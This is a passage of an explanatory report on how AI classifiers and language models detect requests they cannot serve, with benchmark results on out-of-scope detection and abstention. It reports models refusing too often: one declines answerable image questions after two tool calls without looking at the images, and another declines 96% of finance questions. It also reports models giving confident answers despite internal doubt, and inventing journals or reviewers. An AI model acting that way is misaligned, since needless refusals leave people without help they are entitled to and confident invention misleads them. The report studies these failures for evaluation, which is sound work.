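Some evidence suggests that users accept broader answers when an app offers them. After the new model reached the iNaturalist website in May 2019, users made many more identifications from suggestions at the level of order or above. Part of this increase came from Seek, which began sending observations to iNaturalist a week later and tends to suggest larger groups. The developers also checked whether users withdrew or disagreed with identifications of flies and spiders less often under the new model. They saw a slight improvement but described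 the difference as not glaring.

The effect of the message can't be separated from the effect of the model in these observations, since both changed at the same time. The complaints are also biased, because they come largely from experienced users who spend their time correcting mistakes and have little reason to write about novices who read the warning and chose sensibly.

### Wording a refusal

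Some iNaturalist users objected to the word "we" in the message because newcomers might not realise it meant a computer model and could assume that the site's staff and experts endorsed the ten suggestions. One user proposed saying that the AI wasn't confident and calling the list "possibilities". This wording would tell readers that an AI had produced the list and that the top entry wasn't a recommendation.

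Other users wanted a number showing how confident the app was in each suggestion. One idea in the thread *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions* was to give the top suggestion a score of one and the others fractions of it. This would make ties obvious, but the top suggestion would score one even for the gnome. An objector in the thread worried that new users, especially students, would rely too heavily on any number they saw.

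The newer iPhone app displays match percentages. In *Feature parity request*, Bora asked for them on Android too, because they help users decide which suggestion to check first. Another user in the thread asked whether nine out of ten suggestions scored at 90% would be right, or whether the score measured how closely the photograph resembled the training images. The user also asked whether location affected the score. People can compare suggestions without knowing the answers, but they need them to decide whether to trust any of the suggestions.

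iRecord, a British site for wildlife records, uses colours instead. The Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* explains that it shows probabilities up to 39% as red, those from 40% to 69% as amber and higher ones as green, to reduce the risk from overconfident models. Colours do avoid the false precision of a figure like 87%. But if a model gives a species outside its catalogue 95% for the wrong name, the user sees green.

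A broader answer can also mislead through its wording. The bloodroot is the only species in its genus, *Sanguinaria*, so anyone sure of the genus should be equally sure of the species. Users in *Don't suggest genus for monotypic genera (computer vision)* found that the app sometimes labeled such a genus "pretty sure" and listed the species below it only as a suggestion. Cautious users chose the genus, and others then had to correct the record. A reply that seems to come from iNaturalist's staff supported naming the species instead, if the site's list of species for the genus was complete.

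MonuMAI's four checks could make its refusals much more informative, because the app can record which check a photograph failed. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues point out that each check corresponds to an idea that users understand, such as "non-building" or "unknown style". A user whose photograph failed the building check could try again from further back, while a failed style check would tell them that another picture of the same church probably won't help.

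But a specific reason can still be wrong. The monument check rejected about 6% of the monuments in known styles, and the message "This is not a monument" would have been false for all of them. "The app did not recognise a monument in this photograph" would have been accurate, and it leaves users free to disagree if, for example, they can see that scaffolding is hiding half of a cathedral's façade. The message could then list the four styles the app covers and suggest a clearer view, since the photograph may have caused the rejection.

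## How well do chat assistants and language models recognise requests they cannot serve?

Customers often don't know what a chat assistant can do. A bank's assistant may handle balances and transfers, but someone will still ask it for football results. Many assistants sort each request into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as "check balance" or "transfer money", each of which triggers an action. The list is similar to a publisher's list of journals, but the software for building these assistants usually includes a way to refuse requests that match nothing on it.

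Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can do the same sorting or answer without a list. One detected many unsupported requests that an older kind of classifier missed. But some of the newest models decline a large share of questions they could have answered.

### The fallback intent

Dialogflow, Google's software for building assistants, compares each request with example phrases that the developer wrote for each intent. Dialogflow gives each possible match a confidence score from 0 to 1, according to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*. The assistant acts on the highest-scoring intent if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the assistant uses a *fallback intent* and tells the user that nothing matched.

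The default threshold in Dialogflow CX, one version of the product, is 0.3, according to Google Cloud. If the football question scored 0.35 for "check balance" and less for everything else, the assistant would read out the customer's balance.

Microsoft has a similar "None" intent, which developers can't delete. The assistant can choose it when the top score is below a threshold, or when the request resembles examples the developer has added to the intent. Dialogflow also accepts such examples. Google Cloud's *Default intents* describes a room-booking service that might confuse "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" with "I'd like to book a room". The developer can add the first sentence to the fallback intent, but only after thinking of it or finding it in the logs.

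Dialogflow's stock replies include "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" This works for a badly worded request, but the football fan will only rephrase the question and get the same reply. Older documentation from Rasa, another maker of such software, describes a longer procedure in which the assistant first asks the user to confirm its best guess. If the user says no, it asks for a rewording, and if it still can't find the right intent, it can hand the conversation to a person. It also has a threshold for ties, based on the gap between the top two scores.

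The developer still has to choose the thresholds. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a thread on Rasa's forum, a developer had set the main threshold at 0.7 and found that some of the assistant's own intents scored only about 0.6. Someone replied that the right setting is an open research question and depends heavily on the data.

### From CLINC150 to language models

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well assistants recognise requests they cannot serve. Its dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests that cover 150 intents, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. The unsupported requests are deliberately similar to the supported ones. For example, the assistant can send a text to mom, but "Create a contact labeled mom" is unsupported. Larson and colleagues asked paid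 workers to write unsupported requests, but only about 69% of the results were unsupported.

One study compared two ways for an intent classifier to refuse unsupported requests. The first adds a 151st intent for these requests and trains it on 100 examples. The second refuses a request when the classifier's top probability falls below a threshold.

| System | Method | Supported requests given the right intent | Unsupported requests caught |
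|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (an early language model) | Extra intent | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Dialogflow | Extra intent | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| Dialogflow | Threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa | Extra intent | 91.5% | 45.3% |
| Rasa | Threshold | 90.9% | 31.2% |

All of these systems handled supported requests well but missed many unsupported ones. The way Larson and colleagues set the thresholds may have contributed to these misses. They chose the thresholds that gave the best overall score on 3,000 supported requests and 100 unsupported ones. If every request counted equally, a system that missed all 100 unsupported requests would have lost only about three percentage points.

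Adding training examples helped more than changing the system's design. With 250 unsupported training examples instead of 100, BERT with an extra intent for unsupported requests caught 59.2% of such requests. A two-stage system, which first decides whether a request is supported and then picks an intent, caught at most 46.5% with BERT and the same 250 examples.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same task. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on the full dataset. They gave Claude the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", but no training examples.

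| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported requests given the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Unsupported requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 98% | 84% |
| False refusals, as a share of supported requests | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The last two rows follow from the scores in the paper. Claude caught far more unsupported requests than RoBERTa, but it also wrongly refused about 15 times as many supported ones. Those wrong refusals have little effect on the results of this test, where 18% of requests were unsupported. If only 2% were unsupported, about a third of Claude's refusals would be correct, compared with 83% of RoBERTa's.

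Larson and colleagues would probably still prefer Claude's errors. They argue that an unsupported request that goes unrecognised gets a completely wrong response, while a user who is wrongly refused is only asked to try again or told what the assistant covers. But Claude was slower, taking about a second per request compared with 2.4 milliseconds.

The language model's other advantage is that a developer can change its list of intents without retraining the model. When Rodrigues and Vas split the intents between two imaginary apps, a RoBERTa trained on the first app got 0% right on the second because it could only give the first app's answers. Claude got 93.9% right when given the second app's list. This would help a publisher that often launches journals.

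*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found, however, that language models detected unsupported requests better when they had fewer intents to choose from. A journal finder with thousands of titles might therefore use an ordinary search to pick twenty before it asks the model. But if the search drops the one suitable journal, the model may correctly report that none of the twenty fits, and the tool will wrongly tell the author that it has no match.

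### Documents on the right subject without the answer

Other assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which they search a collection of documents and give the closest passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The search scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, but a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search finds Wikipedia's page on calculators, which would pass a threshold on the search score but doesn't explain the button.

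*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. The documents are sufficient if they also say that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

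Joren and colleagues applied this definition at scale by using a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to read each question with its documents and classify the documents as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. It classified the documents as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they sampled from Musique, a collection of questions that require several facts.

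Adding documents made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain it, every model often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

A tool that refused whenever its documents were insufficient would avoid many of those errors, but it would also lose correct answers, since the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training, or the question was yes-or-no and a guess had an even chance of being right.

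Thakur and colleagues measured both kinds of error with NoMIRACL, a dataset in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions and judged whether any of up to ten Wikipedia passages contained the answer, and the models had to make the same judgement. Llama 2 and Orca 2 claimed to have found an answer in more than 88% of the cases where there was none. Mistral and Llama 3 made this mistake less often, but wrongly reported no answer in up to 74.9% of the cases where there was one. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two errors.

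Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are much better at noticing that evidence is missing. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that use software tools to answer questions from satellite images. It included 12 questions that couldn't be answered from the evidence and ran each one three times per model. Ten of the 12 models declined to answer in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash declined in only five.

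Some of the newest models also declined questions they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, declined all 36 runs on unanswerable questions, but also 38.8% of the runs on questions about recognising things in the images. It usually gave up after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 4.2% of the recognition runs and still declined 35 of the 36 unanswerable ones. Of the 25 recognition questions that Astra declined every time, Opus answered 12 correctly every time, so at least those 12 could be answered from the available evidence, and Astra declined them because of how it worked.

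### When a language model suggests the journal

The historian could instead ask a chat assistant where to send the article on manorial courts. A language model writes a journal's name piece by piece, so it isn't limited to a catalogue. It might suggest a journal of legal history that no biomedical tool lists. It might also produce a fitting name for a journal that doesn't exist, say the *Journal of Manorial Inheritance*. JANE's suggestions for this article would be poor, but they would all be real journals.

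An invented reviewer can cause more trouble than an invented journal. If the workshop's organisers ask for an expert on medical liability, the model might combine a plausible name with a real university. The organisers may then waste time searching for this person, or find a real academic with the same name who works on something else.

A developer can check every journal a model suggests against a real catalogue. This removes invented journals, but it doesn't test whether the real ones suit the manuscript. Suppose a model suggests ten journals, of which three are invented, four are real but unsuitable and three are good. The check raises the share of good suggestions from 30% to 43%, but four of the remaining seven are still unsuitable.

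The lookup also removes a useful warning. A model that invents three out of ten journal names may have little information about the subject, and an author who couldn't find those journals might have distrusted the rest. A developer could therefore have the tool count the discarded names and refuse, or show a warning, when there are too many. If all ten fail the lookup, the tool has nothing to suggest, but a suitable journal may still exist.

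Reviewers need a stricter check because two people can share a name. The tool would have to find the person's publications and confirm that they cover the paper's subject, which brings back the problem of estimating expertise.

The developer can give the model a list of real journals and tell it to choose one or answer "none of these", instead of checking names afterwards. The model then has to detect when no journal on the list fits, as when none of the publisher's forty journals suited the dental radiology paper.

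In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts instead of journals. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with four answers and the option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one and asked again.

| Model | Declined with the right answer on the list | Declined with it removed |
|---|---|---|
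| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

A perfect model would go from 0% to 100%. The eight models tested rose by about five percentage points on average, and only Astra's and Fable's increases were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Astra's scores imply that it picked a wrong answer about 3% of the time when the right one was available and 26% of the time when it wasn't, so its high rate of refusal doesn't necessarily mean that it is good at spotting a list with no right answer. In many cases, it could identify the right answer when it was there but chose a wrong one when it was missing. A journal finder with this weakness could work well for papers that suit one of its journals and still make many bad suggestions for the dental radiologist.

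Language models generated and checked these questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible. Choosing a journal is also less clear-cut than answering a factual question, because several journals may suit the same paper.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A request can also be impossible to serve because it leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight.

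AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of them by deleting the information before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. They counted a reply as declining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

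The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining requests they could not serve. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this, by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Giving a model more room to reason made its answers more accurate but did not make it decline more often, and sometimes made it decline less often.

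Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts about a question, or invented the missing details, but was followed by a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but don't decline to answer it.

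Developers can also train models to refuse. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to write a fixed "I don't know" when it declines, so software can detect the refusal without another model to interpret it. A matching tool would need a similar fixed response to count its refusals or trigger a fallback.

In the AbstentionBench tests, models declined too rarely, but they were usually right when they did. Some newer models decline too often. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave several of them 1,800 multiple-choice questions on finance from January to September 2026, a period that much of their training data may predate. It compared their answers with and without an "I don't know" option.

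| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when allowed to | Right when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

For every 1,000 questions, Astra gave about 35 right answers when it could decline and 538 when it had to answer. Random guessing among four options would get 250. Whether Astra declined too often depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, its refusals were worthwhile unless a refusal is more than about half as bad as a wrong answer. Declining this often may be sensible for a financial decision, but few authors would return to a journal finder that refused 96% of manuscripts.

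### A threshold, a permission or a judge?

A developer who wants a language model to refuse more reliably can have the tool compare a score with a threshold, tell the model that it may answer "no match", or use a separate model to judge whether an answer is possible.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared the first two on short factual questions. The instructions stated the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a threshold of 75%, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns 0.75. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 50 + 20 × 0.75 = 65, while declining every question would score 75.

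The 12 models in Moon's main test, all small, did worse than this always-decline policy. An extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Without it, the models refused slightly less often at the stricter threshold.

The models may have been poor at estimating their chances of being right, so Moon also gave them that probability, and they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models may do better, since Moon notes that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test declined to answer more often as the threshold rose.

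Permission to abstain has a strong effect, but a developer cannot easily predict it. When GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to answer "I don't know" to the finance questions, it did so 87% of the time. It was also allowed to abstain from the Arctic questions but hardly ever did, even when the right answer was missing. The tests differed in subject and wording, and either could have caused the gap. A developer who adds "or answer 'no match'" to a journal finder's instructions would have to test that exact wording on real manuscripts. AbstentionBench got better results with longer instructions that described when to decline, which led to more refusals without making those refusals much less accurate.

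A threshold works more predictably when ordinary software applies it. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its earlier answer was right, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes". The software corrected these probabilities using questions with known answers, and refused whenever the result fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold never reduced the number of refusals.

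At a 50% threshold, this method clearly beat the permission line, but at 75% the advantage was uncertain. When Moon applied the correction from one set of trivia questions to another, the method did worse than the permission line at 75%. A journal finder with a threshold set on medical papers might have the same problem with engineering papers.

The third option, a separate judge, can check things that the model's confidence may not reflect, such as whether the documents contain an answer. But the judge's errors become the tool's errors, and the model that Yang and colleagues trained to judge reviewers made many.

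Joren and colleagues used a simple formula to combine a judge's label of the documents as sufficient or insufficient with the answering model's estimate of its chance of being right. The system declined to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. At the same refusal rate, this generally gave more accurate answers than using the model's confidence alone, by more than 10 percentage points in the best case. Adding the judge's label made no difference for a weak model on the difficult Musique questions, probably because most of the model's answers were wrong anyway. They also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

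A journal finder could use the same combination, with a judge that compares the manuscript with each shortlisted journal's recent articles and a threshold set on manuscripts from every field the tool covers. The developer could test it much as Wilcox and colleagues tested their models, by removing every journal that publishes dental radiology from the catalogue, submitting published dental radiology papers, and counting how often the tool still suggests a journal. Running the same papers with the full catalogue would show how often the tool refuses even when suitable journals are available.

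## Why do refusals remain unreliable?

Every system described so far makes both kinds of error. A developer can fix some of these errors with a better model or threshold. Others would remain, because the training data contain no examples of what the tool should refuse, or because people disagree about what it should refuse.

### What in-scope examples can't teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined whether any method could learn to detect out-of-scope inputs from in-scope examples alone. They call detection *learnable* if some method satisfies

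average error after n examples − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs that the tool might face.

If any combination of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs is possible, detection isn't learnable. One reason is overlap, where the same input could be in scope or out of scope. Suppose abstracts about consent to surgery make up 10% of in-scope manuscripts and 30% of out-of-scope ones. Some come from surgeons and some from lawyers, but the abstracts look alike, so the tool has to accept them all or refuse them all. The table shows the resulting errors as a share of all manuscripts.

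| Prevalence of out-of-scope manuscripts | Errors if the tool accepts them | Errors if the tool refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 15% | 5% |

Accepting is better when the prevalence of out-of-scope manuscripts is below 25%, and refusing is better above that. But in-scope articles contain no information about that prevalence, or about how many out-of-scope manuscripts will look like this one. Knowing the prevalence wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence.

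Detection can fail even without overlap, because any corpus leaves gaps between its articles. For example, a manuscript on dialysis contracts might fall between a corpus's articles on kidney disease and those on hospital costs. Two publishers could supply the same training articles but disagree about whether this manuscript is in scope. No method could give both publishers the right answer from those articles alone.

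Fang and colleagues show that, for standard neural networks, ruling out overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A web form with a length limit technically meets this condition, but no corpus could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible abstracts.

A more useful assumption is that a gap separates in-scope from out-of-scope inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the case where every out-of-scope input is more than some distance τ from every in-scope one. Their method accepts an input only if the training examples and this assumption together rule out its being out of scope. A journal matcher using this method would accept a manuscript if at least one article in its corpus is within τ of it. If the assumption holds, the matcher never accepts an out-of-scope manuscript, and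 it wrongly refuses in-scope manuscripts less often as the corpus grows.

In general, nobody can say in advance how many articles this will take. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a fixed number is enough if the in-scope inputs also lie within a region of limited size. They also get positive results under other assumptions, such as that in-scope inputs are smoothly distributed and don't overlap with out-of-scope ones. Another result requires the in-scope region to be *convex*, meaning that any point on a straight line between two in-scope inputs is also in scope. That assumption is doubtful for a multidisciplinary journal that publishes on surgery and physics but nothing in between.

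The best reply to the impossibility results is that they concern detectors that must succeed in every possible case, including the worst. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data have favourable properties and are closer to average cases. This is reassuring for far inputs like the article on manorial courts. Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the best achievable error when there is a gap. But they consider it an open question when near inputs can be detected. In the invented results for a biomedical matcher, the article on hospital negligence was closer to the corpus than the badly translated malaria trial, so any τ large enough to admit the trial would also admit the negligence article.

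### Scores that measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the usual scores don't give the probability that an input came from outside the training corpus. A distance score measures how far the input's embedding is from the training examples, and a confidence score measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others.

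In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The researchers then tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and its embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

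To see how much information embeddings contain, the researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though developers usually can't train on the unfamiliar ones. Even with embeddings from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs. The researchers treat this as a limit on any score based on those embeddings. But the classifier could draw only flat boundaries, so a more flexible one might do somewhat better.

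Distance scores also reflect differences unrelated to scope. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in the embeddings, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so to choose the right ones, a developer would have to know in advance what users will submit.

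Confidence scores are unreliable for inputs that fit several classes, like the paper on diabetes in pregnancy. The classifiers often gave low confidence scores to familiar photographs that showed several objects, and the AUROC for distinguishing these from unfamiliar photographs was only about 60%. A classifier also labelled unfamiliar pictures of striped textures about as confidently as familiar photographs.

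The paper found similar problems with text. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96.3% accuracy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two unfamiliar collections. Random scores would have led it to accept about 95%. The SNLI result is less worrying because that collection poses the same task with different sentences, so a tool could reasonably answer. QNLI poses a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question.

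The usual remedies also have limits. Researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had been altered. A journal matcher trained this way might get worse at finding a journal for the malaria trial.

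A generative model doesn't solve the problem either, because an improbable input isn't necessarily out of scope. Suppose each manuscript is a single number. In-scope numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, out-of-scope numbers follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-scope numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability. But 2 is about seven times as common among out-of-scope numbers as among in-scope ones, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. Using the perfect model to flag improbable numbers gives an AUROC of 86%, while treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 92%.

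The simple rule works better only because it relies on out-of-scope numbers tending to be larger, which developers can't learn from in-scope examples. The paper calls for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But such an estimate requires some knowledge or assumption about the out-of-scope inputs, which the developer usually lacks.

An imperfect score can still be useful if out-of-scope inputs tend to get worse scores than in-scope ones. The paper acknowledges that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests and that extensive training on many classes generally helps. Its results are a good reason to test a score on out-of-scope inputs that closely resemble in-scope ones before trusting it, but they don't show that a tool would work better without a score.

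### Whose idea of scope?

To count a tool's errors, evaluators must first decide which manuscripts are in scope. They can use a journal's description of itself, but it may not match what the journal publishes. Santos and Mendonça (2022), in *Do papers (really) match journals’ “aims and scope”?*, compared 16,803 abstracts from 20 journals on innovation with the journals' descriptions. Their classifier matched abstracts to descriptions with 80% accuracy. Judging by the descriptions, the content published by a quarter of the journals might have been of more interest to other journals.

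This doesn't mean that the editors chose the wrong papers. In *Computational Innovation Studies*, the thesis behind the article, Santos (2021) found that six journals' descriptions were more than 80% similar to that of *Research Policy*, the leading journal in the field. Descriptions this similar are a weak basis for deciding where a paper belongs.

Subject categories aren't always better. *The accuracy of field classifications for journals in Scopus* (Thelwall and Pinfield, 2024) compared the words in journals' article titles and abstracts from 2022 with those typical of each of 333 categories in Scopus, a large database of publications. It counted a journal as a specialist in its closest category if the journal was at most 75% as similar to any other category. Among larger journals with only one official category, 20 of the 21 in dermatology were specialists in that category, but only two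 of the 45 in general mathematics were.

The categories can also be misleading as training labels. *Nature* mainly publishes biology, but it came out closest to general physics and astronomy because that category mostly contained biology articles from *Nature Communications*. A tool trained on such labels could learn to treat biology papers as physics.

Interdisciplinary manuscripts are especially hard to label. Suppose the article on hospital negligence and two journals have these word weights:

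| Word | Negligence article | Surgical journal | Law journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgery | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| patient | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| consent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| court | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| precedent | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The article's cosine similarity is 0.75 with the surgical journal and 0.70 with the law journal. The article examines whether judges apply the standard of care consistently, whereas the surgical journal publishes studies of whether operations are safe. The word weights capture the shared subject but not the difference between these questions. The lower similarity is 93% of the higher one, so a journal full of such articles wouldn't count as a specialist under Thelwall and Pinfield's rule.

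Editors might also disagree about whether the article is in scope. One surgical editor could reject it because the journal's reviewers can't assess legal arguments, while another might want it for a special issue on litigation. Such disagreements can change a tool's test results. Suppose editors label 200 test manuscripts as out of scope and the tool refuses 170 of them, a catch rate of 85%. If other editors had labeled the remaining 30 as in scope, the same tool would have a catch rate of 100%.

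But the dermatology result suggests that some fields have fairly clear boundaries. For other fields, a developer could ask several editors to label each test manuscript, then report results separately for the manuscripts they disagree on.

### New fields and old corpora

A tool that accepts only manuscripts close to its existing articles will tend to refuse work in a new field. Suppose a journal matcher measures the distance to the tenth-nearest article, and its corpus gains four articles on a newly discovered infection in the first year and eight in the second. At the end of the first year, at least six of the ten articles nearest to a new paper on the infection must be about something else. By the end of the second year, all ten could be about the infection. Peer review and indexing also delay the addition of new articles to the corpus, so the earliest papers are the most likely to be refused.

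Information about journals also becomes outdated. Thelwall and Pinfield note that a journal's focus can shift, and that some fields may have developed after Scopus created its categories. A journal might start welcoming papers on the new infection long before its published articles reflect the change. Old subjects can also disappear from a corpus that covers only recent years, as JANE's does.

Refreshing the corpus gives new subjects closer neighbours, but the developer also needs to recalibrate the threshold. Suppose 5% of held-out articles were originally more than 0.72 from their tenth neighbour. After the corpus doubles, most articles have closer neighbours, and the distance that 5% of them exceed falls to 0.66. If the threshold stays at 0.72, the tool will refuse fewer than 5% of in-scope manuscripts but will also accept more out-of-scope ones.

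Recalibrating without refreshing the corpus causes a different problem. The new held-out articles would include papers on the infection, which are far from everything in the old corpus. This could raise the threshold, so that the tool accepts more papers on the infection but also more on law.

Even after both steps, the tool could refuse every paper on the infection and still have an overall false-refusal rate of 5%, if these papers make up only 1% of in-scope manuscripts. The developer would have to look at the refused manuscripts to notice.

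Hodge and colleagues describe how developers of autonomous systems plan for such changes. The developers monitor whether their original assumptions still hold, and decide in advance how to respond to an alert, assess its impact and fix the cause. For a journal matcher, a group of very similar refused manuscripts could serve as an alert. Someone could then read them to find out whether they come from a new field of medicine or from law students who have started using the tool.

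### Who gets the false refusals?

False refusals may be more common for papers from small fields, papers by authors writing in a second language and papers in an unusual style. The evaluations of JANE, Manuscript Matcher and the reviewer-matching systems described earlier don't report false refusals separately for these groups, so they can't show how large any differences are. The closest evidence is for the MEDLINE classifier, whose developers found that it performed better for some fields than for others.

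Differences are likely because papers on rare subjects have more distant neighbours and scores depend on style as well as subject, as MonuMAI's trouble with awkward photographs suggests.

An awkward translation may make a manuscript look unfamiliar, while place names can make it look too similar to unrelated work. Thelwall and Pinfield give the example of Spanish-language journals of law and politics, which may mention the same countries and cities in different contexts. Such names are rare in the database as a whole, so they can strongly influence similarity.

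Studies of journal scope often leave out the journals where problems may be worst. Thelwall and Pinfield's main results cover only journals with at least 100 articles in 2022, and they warn that this underrepresents the arts and humanities. An earlier study they describe required at least 100 citation links per journal, which excluded 24% of journals, mainly new ones and those in the arts and humanities.

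Small samples can also hide the problem. If a tool wrongly refuses 10% of manuscripts in a field, a test of 20 manuscripts has a 12% chance of showing no false refusals at all. With 200 manuscripts, the measured rate would usually be between about 6% and 14%. If a field has fewer manuscripts than that, the developer could combine it with similar small fields or run the test over several years.

Style is easier to isolate. A developer could machine-translate 200 in-scope abstracts into another language and back, then submit both versions to the tool. If the translations preserve the meaning but the tool refuses 15% of them and only 5% of the originals, the wording must account for the difference. The developer could then add less polished abstracts to the training and calibration data, or set separate thresholds for groups with different scores.

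### Inputs written to look like a match

Research has shown that people can manipulate reviewer matching by writing inputs to look like a good match. Tests on ordinary submissions don't measure this risk, so conference organisers need to review assignments themselves when someone could gain from a particular match.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

Fang and colleagues conclude from their results that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere. The developer of a journal matcher therefore needs to test it on the kinds of manuscripts it will receive. For a biomedical tool, the test could include these groups:

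| Test manuscripts | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Recent in-scope papers from every field | False refusals by field |
| The same papers in rough or translated English | False refusals caused by style |
| Near out-of-scope papers, such as medical law | Catch rate for near inputs |
| Far out-of-scope papers, such as medieval history | Catch rate for far inputs |
| In-scope papers whose suitable journals the developer has removed from the catalogue | Suggestions made when no journal fits |
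| A random sample of real submissions, labelled by editors | Prevalence, and the mix of near and far inputs |

The last group is necessary because a test can contain a much larger share of easy cases than real submissions do. Suppose a tool catches 90% of out-of-scope manuscripts that are far from its training corpus and 50% of those that are near it. If nine-tenths of the out-of-scope manuscripts in a test are far, the overall catch rate is 86%. But if 40 of every 1,000 real submissions are out of scope, and 30 of those are near, the tool catches nine far manuscripts and 15 near ones, a catch rate of 60%.

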